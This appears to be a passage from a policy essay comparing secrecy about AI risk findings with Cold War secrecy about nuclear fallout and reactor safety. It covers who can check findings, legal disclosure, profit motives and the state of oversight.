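| What disclosure gives an attacker | Little from most scores, a lot from attack methods | Little from fallout doses, a lot from designs | Little from accident estimates, a lot from security plans |
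| Who can check | Government testers, invited outsiders, and anyone with an account after release | Cleared overseers; outsiders can measure fallout | A separate regulator, courts and public hearings |

Secrecy about AI is worse for users than secrecy about nuclear weapons or reactors, because AI has many users and they have choices to make. For example, a company choosing a chatbot could use the chatbot's test results. Ordinary Americans in 1955 had no such decision to make about nuclear weapons. Reactors are closer to AI, but most households cannot choose the power station that supplies them. AI users who distrust a secretive developer can at least close their accounts, an option that people exposed to nuclear fallout did not have.

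Non-users are in much the same position in all three cases because none of them agreed to the danger under any theory of consent. Nuclear secrecy has done more known damage so far. No secret AI finding has a known toll comparable to the cancers that a warning about contaminated milk might have prevented, although Americans waited four decades for an estimate of those cancers. A warning in the 1950s would also have been unusually useful, because parents could have acted on it by switching to tinned milk. Few non-users could do as much with a finding about AI, apart from hospitals and companies that can repair their computers.

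Private development makes AI risk findings harder for the public to obtain but legally easier to disclose. Campaigners have no right to a company's test results like the one freedom-of-information law gave them to seek records from the Atomic Energy Commission. But no law makes a company's finding about hacking or viruses secret from the moment it exists. The company can publish it, and an employee who leaks it is more likely to face a lawsuit than the criminal penalties for revealing restricted nuclear data.

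Profit gives AI developers about as strong a reason to hide bad news as nuclear power companies had, and a stronger one than the military had. But the Atomic Energy Commission had no shareholders and still withheld its updated study of reactor accidents, so an agency that wants a technology to succeed may be nearly as tempted. The commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress gave those jobs to separate agencies. AI developers still run the first tests on the models they sell.

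Secrecy is easier to defend for some AI findings than it was for either nuclear case. Chemists can learn something about a bomb's design from its debris, but a warning about fallout in milk would not have shown the Soviet Union how to build one. An AI finding can give attackers a weapon, as the encryption weaknesses of 2026 did. A test score is more like an accident estimate, and hiding it harms debate about as much as hiding the updated reactor accident estimate did.

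Outsiders can check a released AI model more easily than almost anything nuclear, so secrecy about it conceals less. Outsiders could sometimes detect fallout, too. In April 1953, students in a radiochemistry class near Albany, New York, noticed after a rainstorm that their Geiger counters were reading up to 1,000 times above normal. The students had fallout to measure, but outsiders cannot test a model that its developer has not released.

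Official checks on AI in the United States are weaker today than those on nuclear technology. Reactors have their own regulator, and even the secret weapons sites have a public safety board. Frontier models have neither, so their oversight is closer to that of reactors in the 1950s.

Delaying publication also harms debate about AI more than debate about reactors. The reactor update came out after eight years, when many of the reactors it concerned had decades left to run and people could still argue about how to make them safer. A finding about an AI model published after eight years would probably concern a product nobody used any more.
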